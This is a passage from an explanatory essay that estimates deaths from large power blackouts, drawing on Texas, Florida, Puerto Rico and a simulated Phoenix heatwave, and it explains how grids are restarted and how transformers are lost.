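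Neighbouring states provide a better test because the same storm hit them hard without causing such widespread blackouts, and they had no spike in deaths, according to KUT (2021). *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compares 231 Texas homes that lost power or water with others in the state, and links the loss to a mortality rate 0.13 percentage points higher. After Hurricane Irma in Florida, deaths within a week were about 25% higher in nursing homes that lost power, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. These comparisons make it likely that power loss caused much of the death toll in Texas.

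The causes of death are harder to separate in Puerto Rico, where the hurricane cut power to the whole island, blocked roads and damaged water supplies. Kishore and colleagues found that the death rate rose by 62%, which means about 38% of the deaths after the hurricane were excess deaths. Families blamed delayed or interrupted medical care for about a third of all the deaths and the hurricane itself for nearly a tenth. Together these shares are close to the 38%, but the study counted only 38 deaths, so the match could be chance. Interrupted care also had causes besides the blackout, such as closed roads and absent doctors.

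### A blackout during a heatwave in Phoenix

The most alarming simulation, in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone, Gronlund and colleagues, 2023), models five-day heatwaves in three US cities. In the blackout version, every home loses power for 48 hours, then gradually regains it over the next 72.

| City | Outdoor temperature | Deaths with power | Deaths with the blackout |
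|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 25 to 36°C | 2 | 6 |
| Detroit | 22 to 35°C | 107 | 221 |
| Phoenix | 32 to 45°C | 19 | about 13,250 |

Few people in Phoenix die from heat while the power is on because almost every home has air conditioning. In the simulation, the blackout also sends more than 800,000 people to emergency departments that have fewer than 3,000 beds in total.

The estimated death toll for Phoenix is probably much too high. Research on heat deaths relates them to outdoor temperature, so Stone and colleagues had to convert people's indoor heat exposure into an equivalent outdoor temperature. In a city full of air conditioners, indoor temperatures normally change very little when it gets hotter outside. If people's average exposure normally rises by only 0.1°C for each extra degree outdoors, the 6.4°C rise in average exposure during the blackout would count as 64 extra degrees outdoors.

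A rough check supports this doubt. A city the size of Phoenix normally has about 140 deaths in five days. In the study, the risk of death rises by about 5.5% per degree of outdoor heat. If everyone faced the same risk, 13,250 extra deaths would require an equivalent temperature about 85°C above the point where heat starts to kill. No data exist for such heat. The average exposure in the blackout was 32.7°C, a temperature many people in hot countries live with.

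The simulation also assumed that everyone stayed at home, with no evacuation or cooling centres. On the other hand, it did not count deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals. A long blackout in a Phoenix heatwave could plausibly kill hundreds or thousands of people, but the study gives little basis for a precise number. Its results on prevention are more convincing. Highly reflective roofs cut the simulated deaths in Phoenix by 66%, and street trees cut them by 27%.

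### Restarting a dead grid

The length of a blackout depends largely on whether operators can restart the grid from nothing, which engineers call a black start. They follow roughly these steps:

1. Control-room staff split the dead grid into sections, so that customers do not all reconnect at once.
2. A station that can start by itself, often with the help of a small diesel generator, begins to produce power.
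3. Operators send that power along one line to a larger station, which needs it to run pumps and fans before it can start.
4. They reconnect customers in small blocks and raise generation to match each block.
5. They join neighbouring islands once their frequency, voltage and timing match.

Reconnecting customers is delicate because each island is small. Suppose an island's machines store 2 gigawatt-seconds of rotational energy and operators connect 20 MW of demand, about 10,000 homes at 2 kW each. The formula for grid frequency gives an initial fall of 50 × 0.02 / (2 × 2), or 0.25 Hz per second. This is slightly faster than the fall caused by losing a large nuclear reactor on the full-sized grid in the earlier example.

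The homes may also draw far more power than usual when they are reconnected. Fridges and heaters normally run at different times, but after hours without power they all switch on at once. Car chargers would add to the surge if they all resumed charging when the power returned.

Every step of a restart requires communication between control rooms, power stations and substations, and those links need electricity. EU rules require grid operators' voice links to have at least 24 hours of backup power. If a restart takes longer than the batteries last, crews may have to drive to substations and operate equipment by hand, with no easy way to report back. A software failure that disabled both the grid and the telephone network could extend a blackout from hours to days.

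Eight separately powered sections of Spain's grid were running by 15:30, three hours after the collapse, according to Power Peak Digest. Digital Substation reports that the official investigation called for black-start tests, which check whether plants can restart without outside power, at least every three years.

Texas came close to needing a black start in much worse conditions. Its grid frequency was below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes, according to The Zweig List, and after nine minutes at that level many more generators could have disconnected. Operators prevented a collapse by cutting off up to 20,000 MW of demand, but restoring full service took more than 70 hours, and people froze without power. A total collapse could have been far deadlier. Regulators later recommended studying whether the state's black-start stations would be available in such cold (Mondaq).

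### When equipment is destroyed

If a relay disconnects a transformer in time, engineers can check the transformer and switch it back on within hours. A short circuit can burn out the windings if the relay fails to trip, which can put the transformer out of service for years.

The largest transformers are hard to replace. They can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers build each one for a particular site. Few factories can make them, and moving one may require a special railway wagon and stronger bridges. In recent years, buyers have typically waited two to four years for delivery. Utilities keep some spares, but a spare with the wrong voltage or other electrical characteristics may not fit.

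Losing transformers at one substation doesn't necessarily cause a blackout. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 of them at the Metcalf substation in California. The utility rerouted power around the site, avoided a major blackout and had the substation working again in 27 days. It would be much harder to keep the power on and make repairs if many key substations were damaged at once and the spares ran out.

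Software commands can destroy machinery. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by repeatedly disconnecting it and reconnecting it out of step with the grid. But this was a deliberate attack that exploited a gap in the machine's protection. Trading errors or synchronised chargers would normally make equipment shut off automatically, which would preserve it for the restart. Widespread accidental damage would probably need a second failure, such as the same wrong relay settings at many substations.

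### From fifty deaths to ten million

An ordinary large blackout can cross California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. At New York's rate of 11 deaths per million people per day, a one-day outage affecting about 4.5 million people would kill about 50. Spain's blackout passed 50 deaths by the central estimate of excess deaths, but the official count was seven. California's law also requires particular conduct by an AI model, which an ordinary blackout might not involve.

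Saeri and colleagues' threshold is a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the financial figure is much easier to reach. Estimates of Hurricane Maria's damage range from about $90 billion to over $100 billion, although much of that came from wind and water rather than the loss of power.

For a blackout to kill ten million people at New York's rate, a billion people would have to be without power for about two and a half years. Even at the simulated Phoenix rate, which is probably far too high, about 1.1 billion people would have to lose power in desert heat.

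The daily death rate would therefore have to rise far above anything in the table. That could happen if water and food supplies failed for weeks and nobody could send help. The failure would have to hit several large regions at once, because a single region can usually get fuel, engineers and food from its neighbours. An electrical cascade cannot cross from North America to Europe, since no power line connects them, but a shared software fault could affect both. To keep the power off for weeks or months, the fault would probably also have to destroy equipment or repeatedly prevent the grid from restarting.

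Estimates of how many people would die if a whole continent lost its infrastructure and had no outside help are little more than guesses. In 2008, a congressman asked William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic attack, about a novel in which only a tenth of Americans survive the loss of their infrastructure. Graham replied that this was in the correct range, but added that there was no experience to go on. The closest modern case is Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, where deaths were 22% above normal over six months. But Puerto Rico had a rich country to supply it, so its death toll is a poor guide to what would happen without outside help.

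The other way an infrastructure failure could kill ten million people is by starting a war. Even a brief, repairable blackout could lead to that many deaths if leaders mistook it for an attack and the conflict became nuclear. Most of the deaths would come from the weapons and the hunger that followed.
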